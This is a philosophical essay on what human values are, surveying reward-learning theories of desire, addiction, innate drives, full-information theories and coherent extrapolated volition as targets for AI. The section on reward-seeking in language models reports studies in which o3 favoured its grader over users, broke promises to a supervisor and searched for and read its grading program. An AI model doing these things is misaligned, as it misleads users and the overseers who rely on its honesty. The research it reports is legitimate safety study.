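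Pober admits that these examples do not refute Arpaly and Schroeder's view. They can say that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. Neither knew exactly what they desired, which is common. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *In Praise of Desire* suggests another reply. It says that when people try a new food and find it rewarding, the reward system causes them to form an intrinsic desire for it. On that reading, Marge's desire for frog legs does begin at the party. But something about her still made the first bite rewarding, and defenders of the view would have to say what that was if it wasn't a desire.

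Pober's more serious argument is about timing. Desires make people try to get things, so a desire must be active before the person has the thing. The received stream registers a reward only once it arrives, but the expected stream can respond at the first sign of it. The active desire that sends someone to the fridge must therefore be activity in the expected stream. Pober adds that an active desire is just a lasting desire switched on, so the lasting desire must belong to the expected stream too.

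The last step is the easiest to resist. Arpaly and Schroeder say that the familiar effects of desires need not be part of what desires are. They could hold that treating P as a reward trains the expected stream, which then moves the person to seek P. The desire would cause the action through earlier learning, without being active at the time. That would explain Juan's case, since he has had plenty of approval in his life. But Marge's supposed desire for frog legs would have had no influence on her before the party, because it hadn't yet led to any learning. Her more general desire for the taste of chicken would have influenced her, so the reply works best together with their redescription of her case.

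Arpaly and Schroeder considered locating desire in the expected stream but rejected the idea because expected rewards are predictions, which are true or false, and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content. For example, a man may both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states differ in how he should respond to them. If he wakes to a grey sky, he should give up the belief, but if he had a machine that controlled the weather, he should use it to satisfy the desire. Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction, as long as the person doesn't treat it as a belief.

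But the reward system does revise its predictions to fit the facts, rather as people revise their beliefs. After the disappointing bite, Homer's learned value for Milky Ways falls towards the reward he received. Pober could reply that the same prediction made Homer buy the bar, and that Homer wants Milky Ways less afterwards. Expected reward seems to have some features of belief and some of desire, so the objection doesn't settle the matter.

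### Addiction

Arpaly and Schroeder use their theory to explain why addicts may deserve less blame for taking drugs. As Pober presents it, the argument has three premises and leads to two conclusions:

1. How much blame people deserve for an action depends on the content and strength of the intrinsic desires behind it.
2. Intrinsic desires are states of the received stream.
3. Addiction makes the expected stream predict more reward from a drug than the drug delivers.
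4. Some of the force behind an addict's drug-taking therefore comes from an inflated prediction and is not part of the desire for the drug.
5. An addict therefore deserves less blame than someone whose desire alone was equally strong.

Pober takes no position on the first premise, rejects the second, and accepts the third. If desires are states of the expected stream, an inflated prediction is a stronger desire, and the first conclusion fails. He adds that this argument therefore gives no reason to blame addicts less, though there may be other reasons to do so.

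Suppose an addicted woman gets a reward of 1 from the drug and 2 from an evening with her sister. Her reward system correctly predicts the reward from her sister's company but always predicts 3 from the drug, so she will tend to choose the drug. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she wants her sister's company twice as much as the drug, and the overprediction is a malfunction. On Pober's, she wants the drug more. An AI that served her desires might therefore help her visit her sister on the first theory and help her get the drug on the second.

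The ordinary learning rule would correct a prediction of 3, because each dose would pull it towards 1. Addiction is different because drugs of abuse flood the reward system with dopamine. A crude way to represent this is to let every dose add a fixed amount D to the prediction error:

V ← V + α(R + D − V)

The learned value then settles at R + D. With R = 1 and D = 2, it stays at 3 no matter how often the woman takes the drug and finds it disappointing.

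The formula also suggests a difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder. They define a reward as something that triggers learning, and the extra dopamine triggers learning too, so they need to explain why the drug's reward isn't 3. They can answer from Schroeder's account of desire, on which it is representations of the desired thing that contribute to the learning signal. Juan's signal is produced by his seeing the smile, whereas the drug acts chemically, whatever the woman perceives or thinks about it. That seems a reasonable distinction, but it means that an examiner must know how each learning signal arose as well as how large it was.

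Pober presents the failure of the blame argument as a consequence of his theory, and it is not an independent reason to accept the theory. Someone confident that an addict's craving overstates what she wants could reject the theory because it has this consequence. The third premise is also less secure than either side needs. Pober takes it from work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, but they don't think the structures in question compute expected and received reward, and he says he is translating their findings into other terms.

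### Would a life of high reward be a good life?

An AI could serve a person's reward function even if desires turned out to be something else. Butlin considers this possibility in a 2021 conference poster. He points out that people value things in several ways: they choose them, they judge them to be good, their brains assign them learned values, and they are disposed to enjoy them or learn from them. Those who want an AI to learn human values must say which of these they mean.

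Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, so he uses lists that some of them have drawn up, with items such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He also uses Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they were connected to it. Many philosophers think that life in the machine would not be good, so a target on which it scored highly would be suspect.

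Butlin counts only innate rewards as part of a person's reward function. The function assigns positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. It doesn't include ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin excludes learned rewards because they depend on a person's circumstances and are learned from the innate function. A fan's passion for a hockey team would therefore at most reflect the reward function, though on Arpaly and Schroeder's view it could be an intrinsic desire.

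Even this short list might make for a fairly good life. If people get high social rewards only from real friendships and family relationships, a high-reward life would contain those, along with plenty of food and little physical suffering. Knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers explain part of this by supposing that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and skills. Other innate rewards might mean that it includes achievement too.

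Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt. One concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment. The textbook agent receives its reward from outside, but a living creature has to work out how rewarding things are from what it perceives. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes that the theory's agent corresponds to something inside the mind, and that the rest of the brain is part of its environment. If so, a surgeon could give someone a high-reward life by stimulating their brain.

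Another doubt is that if reward is pleasure, any very pleasant life scores highly, including one in the experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. Schroeder's evidence that pleasure and the reward system can be separated makes it less likely that reward is simply pleasure. But it doesn't remove the problem of the surgeon, who could stimulate the reward system directly, or show that high social rewards require real friends. A creature that works out its rewards from what it perceives could presumably get them from a good enough imitation of a friend, and Butlin's optimism about friendship depends on ruling that out.

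Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Many researchers think that the brain learns values through several systems, which might use different reward functions. An AI would then need a way to weigh these functions against each other, which the functions themselves wouldn't provide. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, and people may have no reward function at all.

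### Byrnes on innate drives

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has fewer doubts that people have a reward function. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he argues that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from an innate drive. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and, according to *Two subsystems*, makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts out with no knowledge. The Steering Subsystem is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the innate drives.

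Byrnes gives several arguments for tracing even high-minded desires to these drives. If programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing AI system, to zero, it would make random moves forever and never come to pursue justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability as well as aggression, and Byrnes expects the same of humans. He also appeals to David Hume's principle that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be, so a cortex that only learned to predict the world would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

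The argument from MuZero shows that a learner of this type needs some source of reward, but not how closely its eventual goals will resemble that source. Byrnes himself thinks they can differ a great deal. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he uses "valence" for how good or bad the brain judges a thought to be, which determines whether the person keeps the thought and acts on it. An innate drive can set the valence directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain guesses it from past experience. If opening Twitter has often led straight to seeing a new "like", the idea of opening Twitter acquires some of the valence of seeing one. Through long chains of such associations, a concept like justice can come to move people even though no drive refers to it.

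Like Pope and Turner in shard theory, Byrnes separates innate rewards from goals. People build goals, such as getting out of debt, from concepts they learn during their lives, whereas an innate drive is only a small mechanism that emits certain signals in certain situations.

People's reward function and their learned values can also conflict. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would favour the drug, but they decide by their learned values, which are against it. Some people even alter their own reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. If people's deepest values were whatever their reward function favours, people who avoid the drug would be mistaken about their own values, and an AI serving those values would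 have a reason to offer it to them.

Byrnes regards the question of what values are as mostly about definitions, and he prefers to define people's values as what they say when someone asks them, not as their drives. People tend to name things that fit how they see themselves. A smoker who wants to quit feels an urge to smoke but dislikes having it, and she is more likely to mention quitting than smoking. A man can sincerely count being a good friend among his values and still be a bad friend, provided that he feels bad about it, makes excuses or avoids the subject. If he did none of these, Byrnes would conclude that he didn't have the value. Byrnes and Butlin agree that people acquire their other values on the basis of innate rewards, but only Butlin describes those rewards as a person's most fundamental values.

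In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes asks whether an AI that learned as the brain does could acquire good motives from a reward function modelled on human social drives. One such drive, Sympathy Reward, makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He thinks this drive alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Another, Approval Reward, makes it rewarding to be well thought of, and develops into pride, honesty and respect for other people's preferences. He believes an AI would need something like both.

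Byrnes writes part of the piece as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist remarks that normal people wouldn't put others into experience machines against their will, and the pessimist suspects that human culture may drift that way in the long run. Byrnes himself concludes that sympathy could, but wouldn't necessarily, overwhelm an AI's other motives, and that the designers would have to get the balance right.

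His account of how these drives work also bears on Butlin's doubts. According to *Reward Function Design*, a person can get a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment is rewarded by the realisation, and someone who closes their eyes still fears the spider they have just seen. The reward function therefore responds to what people believe as well as to what is in front of them. A woman offered a place in an experience machine might find the thought of leaving her friends for imitations painful, and that pain would count against going in. Once inside and unaware of it, she would no longer have that thought, and her rewards could be as high as the machine's designers chose to make them.

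Byrnes also describes a dilemma for anyone who builds a learner of this kind. If it keeps learning from its reward signals, it will eventually reach situations where the signals no longer match what its designers intended, perhaps because of new technology. If it stops learning from them, its earlier lessons will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. He finds both options unacceptable and thinks humanity faces the same problem with or without AI. If forced to choose, he leans towards continued learning, and hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about.

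### Reward as evidence

People who refuse the addictive drug or the surgeon's electrode seem to regard some rewards as misleading. De Font-Reaulx (2026) builds a theory on this idea in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He thinks philosophers have expected reward both to provide the simple signals that update learned values and to be what a person is ultimately trying to get.

Innate rewards explain well what drives learning. But if they were also what people ultimately value, science and love would matter only as means of stimulating the reward system, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that stimulated it. Some theorists say instead that the real rewards are acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that people have to learn those goals, and that learning them already requires something to aim at.

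His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this to sight, where people use signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. A reward from an electrode is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. Reasoning can also correct the estimates, as when a man who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less before he has taken a bite. The post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes a similar proposal, in which someone who enjoys a first taste of escamoles (edible ant larvae) learns something about their own values.

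In de Font-Reaulx's mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ* fixes the basic value u of each step a person takes. (This θ* is not the brain state θ of the earlier sections.) The person never observes u but receives a signal o, and learns from it by the usual rule. Under standard simplifying assumptions, the learned values still approach the correct ones if the signal is right on average, that is, if

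E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

where a is the action that takes the person from situation s to situation s′. Noise in the signal does no lasting harm. A consistent bias does. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person for whom basic value lies in healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Further meals won't correct that person's learned values, however many there are.

This theory explains why Marge can learn about her values at the dinner table, and it does not have to equate those values with her reward function. Her pleasure in the first bite is good evidence that frog legs are worth eating, unless the signal is faulty. But it is hard to say what the evidence is about. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it correct. He imagines a man called Kurt who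 pursues holiness. A psychologist could explain Kurt's behaviour completely even if nothing is holy.

That may be enough to explain Kurt, but to help the person with the sweet tooth, an AI would need to identify healthy eating as the true target and sugar as the misleading signal. It couldn't do this from the reward signals alone, because a person with the same signals might simply value sweetness. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also doubts that a person's values are just the brain's expected values or its rewards. To decide which signals are misleading, an examiner could consider what the person would conclude with more information and more time to think.

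## The view that values lie where learning and reflection would lead

More experience and more reflection can lead the same person to want different things. If de Font-Reaulx's person with the sweet tooth goes on eating as before, their learned values will settle on sugar. If they also read about diabetes and think about what they want from old age, they may end up wanting vegetables. The first end point is the limit of reward learning, where the brain's estimates of reward would settle after enough experience. The second is the limit of reflection, where a person's wants would settle if they kept learning facts and thinking things over in a way they accept.

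People who hold that values lie where some process would eventually lead nearly always mean reflection. But reflection takes place in a brain that also learns from reward. If such a brain eventually came to value reward itself, a person who reflected for long enough might ask for an implanted electrode to stimulate the brain's reward system directly.

### Does a reward learner come to value reward?

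Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning offer a mathematical case for this view. They give conditions under which a learner ends up with a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, wrote that if cocaine were extremely rewarding, a person who met these conditions would cross the world to get it. He argued that real learners don't meet the conditions because they don't explore thoroughly enough. An AI that tried every action at least once, for example, would quickly destroy itself. Marge is a milder case, since she may never taste frog legs often enough to learn how much she likes them.

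Turner's own account, like shard theory's account of the baby and the juice, is that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, whether or not they were about reward. Someone who ate a pizza because it would "activate my reward circuitry" would become more inclined to act for the sake of reward, but Turner thinks few learners start out with that motive.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever led the robot to tidy. A robot clever enough to understand the button could foresee that pressing it would turn the robot into a button-presser that leaves rubbish on the floor, so it would have a reason not to press. Turner thinks people usually refuse electrodes for the same reason.

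One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce learners that want high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot only ever tidies a blue room, its training selects for seeking blue walls as strongly as for seeking reward.

Turner set a demanding test for what he called a reward optimizer, which must reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He admitted in a footnote that most people would prefer the pleasure without the pizza, unless they needed the calories. He concluded that people value rewarding experiences, but usually weakly and alongside other things.

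In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, without a learned model of the surroundings. He had already acknowledged in the original essay that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He also hadn't worked out what would happen if the learner started as a language model.

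### Reward-seeking in language models

OpenAI's o3 started as a language model and then learned from reward on many tasks, with automated graders scoring its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether o3 had learned to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to test because a model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

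The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, therefore made the two come apart. They took versions of o3 from several stages of one training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The documents for the other copy swapped the preferences. If f is a style of code, the measure is

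gap = (rate of f when only the grader favours f) − (rate of f when only the users favour f)

The gap is zero when a model gives equal weight to both, and positive when the grader has more influence. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over users and over OpenAI's leadership tended to grow during training. The balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what the grader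 was described as rewarding grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

These results go against a strong reading of Turner's essay, though o3 has both of the features he had set aside. Højmark and colleagues also use a weaker test than Turner's, so the results don't show that o3 met his. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also expect the tendency to depend on context, so a model might show it when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

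Not every model trained this way shows the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Some theoretical work tries to explain when reward-seeking will appear. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model that resembles the equations biologists use for competing types in a population. Let p be the share of attempts in which the learner reasons about reward, s the average score of those attempts and l the average score of the rest. In the simplest version of such an equation, p changes at a rate proportional to

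p(1 − p)(s − l)

If the learner never reasons about reward, p stays at 0. If both approaches score equally well, s − l is 0 and neither is favored. In the toy model, both can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the learner uses it, so an early lead can decide the outcome. Adding more kinds of task helps reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that skill at it carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do.

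Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Traits can also spread without contributing to reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), one did so because it tended to accompany rewarded actions, much as the blue walls accompanied Turner's tidy robot.

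The argument from variety seems to apply to people, since the same brain evaluates a person's meals, friendships and work. But seeking reward, in this sense, requires some idea of what produces it. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it, whereas people can't observe their own dopamine neurons and have known about them for less than a century. People have always known about pleasure and approval, however, and a pupil who writes whatever the examiner likes somewhat resembles the late version of o3.

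Overindulgence is weaker evidence. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a learner gets high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. His example is an AI-controlled boat that went round in circles collecting reward without any concept of reward. Someone who can't stop eating crisps may be more like the boat than like o3.

So whether a reward learner comes to value reward depends on where it starts and what it practises. Anyone who places people's values at the limit of reflection therefore can't assume that every long process of learning leads away from the electrode, and has to specify which processes count.

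### What a person would want with full information

Several philosophers have proposed versions of this view, known as full-information theories. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend these theories as a promising basis for an AI's goals. They warn that the easiest way for an AI to satisfy human desires might be to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Full-information theories count only the desires people would reach through informed reflection, and rewiring doesn't produce those.

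Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is the closest to a theory of learning. He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts, without pressure from anyone else. Brandt expected this to weaken mistakenly acquired desires, for example those based on false beliefs or unrepresentative experiences. He also mentions desires exaggerated by early deprivation. The rich man who still saves every penny may have such a desire, and on Brandt's theory it is rational only if it would persist after he had repeatedly and vividly considered all the relevant facts, including how much money he has.

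Allan Gibbard objected that thinking vividly about facts can distort a person's desires as well as correct them. Someone who dwelt on what was going on in their companions' stomachs might lose all desire to eat in company, without having discovered anything wrong with it.

Peter Railton avoids some of these troubles by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty himself, but he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

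Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action. Although he regards desires as dispositions to act, he doesn't think that people always have reason to do what they desire. *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs and their desires were as coherent as possible. Elsewhere, Smith gives the example of a squash player who has just lost and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But the real player might lose control if he went near his opponent, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

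Changing the question gives a different answer in Marge's case. A Marge who had eaten frog legs a hundred times would order them with pleasure, but she would probably want the Marge on her way to the party, who finds the idea disgusting, to try one.

Smith also believes that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Railton's account of a person's good does not require this convergence, because different people can have different ideal advisers. An AI meant to serve everyone would need either some such agreement or a way to proceed without it.

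### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky tries to provide for both possibilities. His essay on CEV begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his "volition" is for box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for a procedure that works out Fred's volition from knowledge of Fred, which might include a complete reading of his brain. He doesn't supply a dynamic, but he describes what it should do, in what he calls poetic terms.

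It should work out what people would want if they knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, and if they thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way and prefer it.

The next condition is that people be more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the justification. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

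The extrapolation should also assume that people had "grown up farther together". An AI that extrapolated each person's values as if they had lived in isolation would miss what people learn from one another, including much of what makes them kinder.

Under the remaining conditions, the AI should act where the extrapolation converges and leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made. It should look for wishes that cohere across people rather than count votes, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. People's wishes about the extrapolation itself also count, so the dynamic checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before working out what it implies.

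Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong along the way, and calls them provisional.

- Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolation. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one, his volition about bananas is muddled.
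- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance Fred would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument before it became obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about positive action. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

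Before publishing, he came to worry that the rules for weighing agreement against disagreement might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, so he moved them to a list of features that humanity might or might not choose. CEV is an "initial dynamic", meant mainly to find out what humanity would want in its place. That could be a different way of extrapolating, a constitution or no AI at all.

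### What CEV holds fixed

CEV does not treat every part of a person in the same way.

| Part of a person | What CEV does with it |
|---|---|
| Present state, including memories and wishes | Uses it as the starting point |
| Beliefs about facts | Brings them into line with what the AI knows |
| Speed and skill of thought | Improves them |
| Desires and character | Lets them change as the person learns, grows and becomes more as they wish to be |
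| Ways of changing one's mind, such as emotion and moral argument | Keeps them at first, apart from influences the person would want left out |
| Method of extrapolation | Lets humanity revise or replace it |

The item in the first row comes closest to staying fixed, but it determines only where the process begins. The item in the fifth row does the most to make the result Fred's own. Yudkowsky describes CEV as passing through "everything that changes our choices", so two people with the same facts can still end up with different volitions because different things move them. His later essay *Morality as Fixed Computation* returns to the question of what stays fixed.

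Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) therefore starts from a person as they are at one moment, keeps much of their learning rule, and replaces ordinary experience with a better education. It may not keep their reward function, because Fred's wish to hate nobody could, if followed far enough, change which events his brain finds rewarding.

The values an infant would come to hold depend heavily on its education. Yudkowsky suspects that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind on its own might produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult human. The expectation that a baby will grow into a person lies in its genes and its parents, not in the baby's psychology. If he is right, the starting state and the learning rule don't even roughly determine the child's volition, and someone has to decide whether the extrapolation includes parents.

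### Whether reflection ends in one place

Reflection might never settle a person's preferences. Someone might long for adventure whenever life is quiet and for quiet whenever it is adventurous, and more thought might only make them switch faster. Yudkowsky's muddled banana-eater is a small example. CEV can safely respond by not acting, but the person presumably still values something. A defender of the limit view can say that the person's values are whichever preferences do settle, such as a liking for company that lasts through both moods.

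If reflection does settle, where it settles may depend on the order of events. Marge would no longer depend on dinner invitations if she could taste without limit, but the order in which a person hears arguments can matter even if she hears them all. Suppose Ana has inherited some money and thinks she should give away 50% of it. One argument supports giving 20%, and another supports 80%. Each time she hears an argument, she moves halfway towards its conclusion, unless the conclusion is more than 30 percentage points from her present view, in which case she dismisses it as extreme.

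If she hears the argument for 20% first, she moves to 35%. The argument for 80% is now 45 points away, so she dismisses it, and each repetition of the first argument takes her closer to 20%. If she hears the arguments in the opposite order, she moves to 65% and eventually approaches 80%. The difference remains however many times she hears both arguments, so more information won't remove it.

How often real people resemble Ana is an empirical question. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project with a small language model, gives a rough idea of how far learners can diverge. It describes 60 training runs in which the model scored its own answers from 0 to 9 and learned from those scores. All the runs started with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, and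 one began to state that its answer deserved full marks. This is not careful reflection, but it is a warning about processes in which the learner's own approval is the only standard, since small accidents early on can change what it approves of later.

Both of Ana's routes lead her to give away at least 20%. Yudkowsky's treatment of spread suggests that an AI should rely on that minimum and leave the rest for her to decide. On this more modest version of the limit view, her values would be what all reasonable courses of reflection have in common, which is likely to shrink as more courses count as reasonable.

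David Sobel raised a different difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives, an ideal adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A well-travelled adviser can't simply add to her own experiences those of an Amish woman who has never learned what the outside world offers. One proposal is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts that anyone's reaction to such a shock would be a good guide to which life was best.

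Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that an adviser must have some personality. Temperament affects what people notice and enjoy, so a shy adviser and a bold one could learn the same facts about a life and appreciate it differently. An adviser able to appreciate every life equally might have so little in common with the person she was advising that her opinion carried no special authority. CEV's measure of distance captures part of this problem. It can give the AI a reason to be careful with an adviser very unlike Fred, but it can't establish whether she still speaks for him.

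An AI could simulate many versions of a person, each acquainted with a few lives, and let them compare what they had learned. No single version would have to hold all the knowledge, which would help with the amnesia problem Sobel raises. The AI would also need a rule for weighing the versions' opinions, and the versions might disagree about that rule.

### Who sets the conditions

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the programmers have to choose the conditions for extrapolating people's values, because no extrapolated person exists yet to ask. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He isn't much troubled by this, provided that people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But with that proviso he is judging where the process should end before it has started.

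He offers a test of fairness. He imagines terrorist programmers writing a powerful AI, and asks what advice he would give them if they honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He couldn't just tell them to adopt his values, so he would tell them not to trust their present selves, to work out what they would want if they knew more and had grown up with the rest of humanity, and to include everyone. He thinks they would have reason to give him the same advice. This is a good argument against writing one's present opinions into an AI. It helps less in choosing how to extrapolate people's values, because two cautious programmers could disagree about that without either being selfish.

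Programmers could also check the result before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would see the extrapolated outcome and could only approve or reject it. He worries that this would give people in the past a veto over the future. An American of 1800 shown the country in 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage. But a judge who approved every outcome would be no safeguard, so a useful judge needs some way to tell moral progress from drift in values.

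David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what entitles anyone to set conditions. People trust a working thermometer over a broken one because there is a temperature for it to measure. Similarly, consulting well-informed people makes sense if there are facts about value that they are better placed to detect. But many full-information theorists deny that there are such independent facts, and hold that things are valuable because people would want them under the right conditions. Enoch argues that these theorists therefore can't use this natural reason for preferring those conditions. He suspects they add the conditions mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that milk is good for Lonnie.

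Sobel defended some idealisation against Enoch in 2009, although he rejects the kind of full-information account that needs one all-knowing adviser. He argued that people want things as they really are, and that information helps them understand what they are choosing. Fred wants the diamond, and he picks box A only because he is wrong about what it contains. This seems a good defence of the condition that people "knew more". It gives less support to conditions that change what Fred is like, since becoming a person who hates nobody isn't a matter of seeing the options more clearly.

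A defender can base those conditions on what people already want. Fred hopes to become less hateful, so extrapolating him in that direction follows his own wish. In 1996, Rosati proposed more generally that what a person would want under ideal conditions bears on their good only if they would care about it under ordinary good conditions, such as being awake and calm. CEV's rule that people's volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" has a similar purpose.

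In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts that a person's present wishes can fully determine which idealised version of them to follow. Many procedures for improving a person look reasonable, but they may produce selves who disagree, and the person's present attitudes may not favour one procedure over the rest. Asking an idealised self to choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because the person must first choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith thinks people must at some point decide what to be guided by, instead of expecting to discover an answer already fixed by their psychology. He still finds idealised selves useful as advisers, whose arguments a person can hear and then accept or reject.

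That would give up much of the limit view. If Ana could see her two possible future selves, one who gives away 20% and one who gives away 80%, each could explain how she got there, but neither could claim that her values were the ones Ana had held all along. Ana might still have a reason to prefer one of them. For instance, she might think that nobody should dismiss an argument just because its conclusion is far from what they already believe. By that standard, both future selves went wrong at the second argument.

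## The view that values lie in a person's standards for changing their values

Ana's standard that nobody should dismiss an argument for having a surprising conclusion is a fact about her as she is now. An examiner could in principle find it in her brain today, without waiting to see who she becomes. If she follows it, the order of the arguments also matters much less. The argument for giving 20% moves her from 50% to 35%, and the argument for 80% then moves her to 57.5%. As the two keep alternating, she ends up swinging between 40% and 60%. She would end up swinging between the same two figures if she had heard the argument for 80% first. To stop swinging she needs another standard, perhaps that the latest argument shouldn't count for more than the one before it. She could then give both equal weight and settle on 50%.

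On this view, an AI should look for Ana's standards for changing her values and work out what she would value if she followed them. Everything the AI needs to know about Ana comes from her present state, as on the view that values lie in how she decides now. But her values may differ from anything she would choose today, as on the view that they lie where reflection would lead. Ana's own standards, rather than a programmer's, determine which changes count.

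Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) partly reflects this view, since Fred's wish to hate nobody helps determine how the AI extrapolates his volition. Higher-order criteria resemble what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, but the criteria also include standards for how to decide, such as Ana's rule about arguments.

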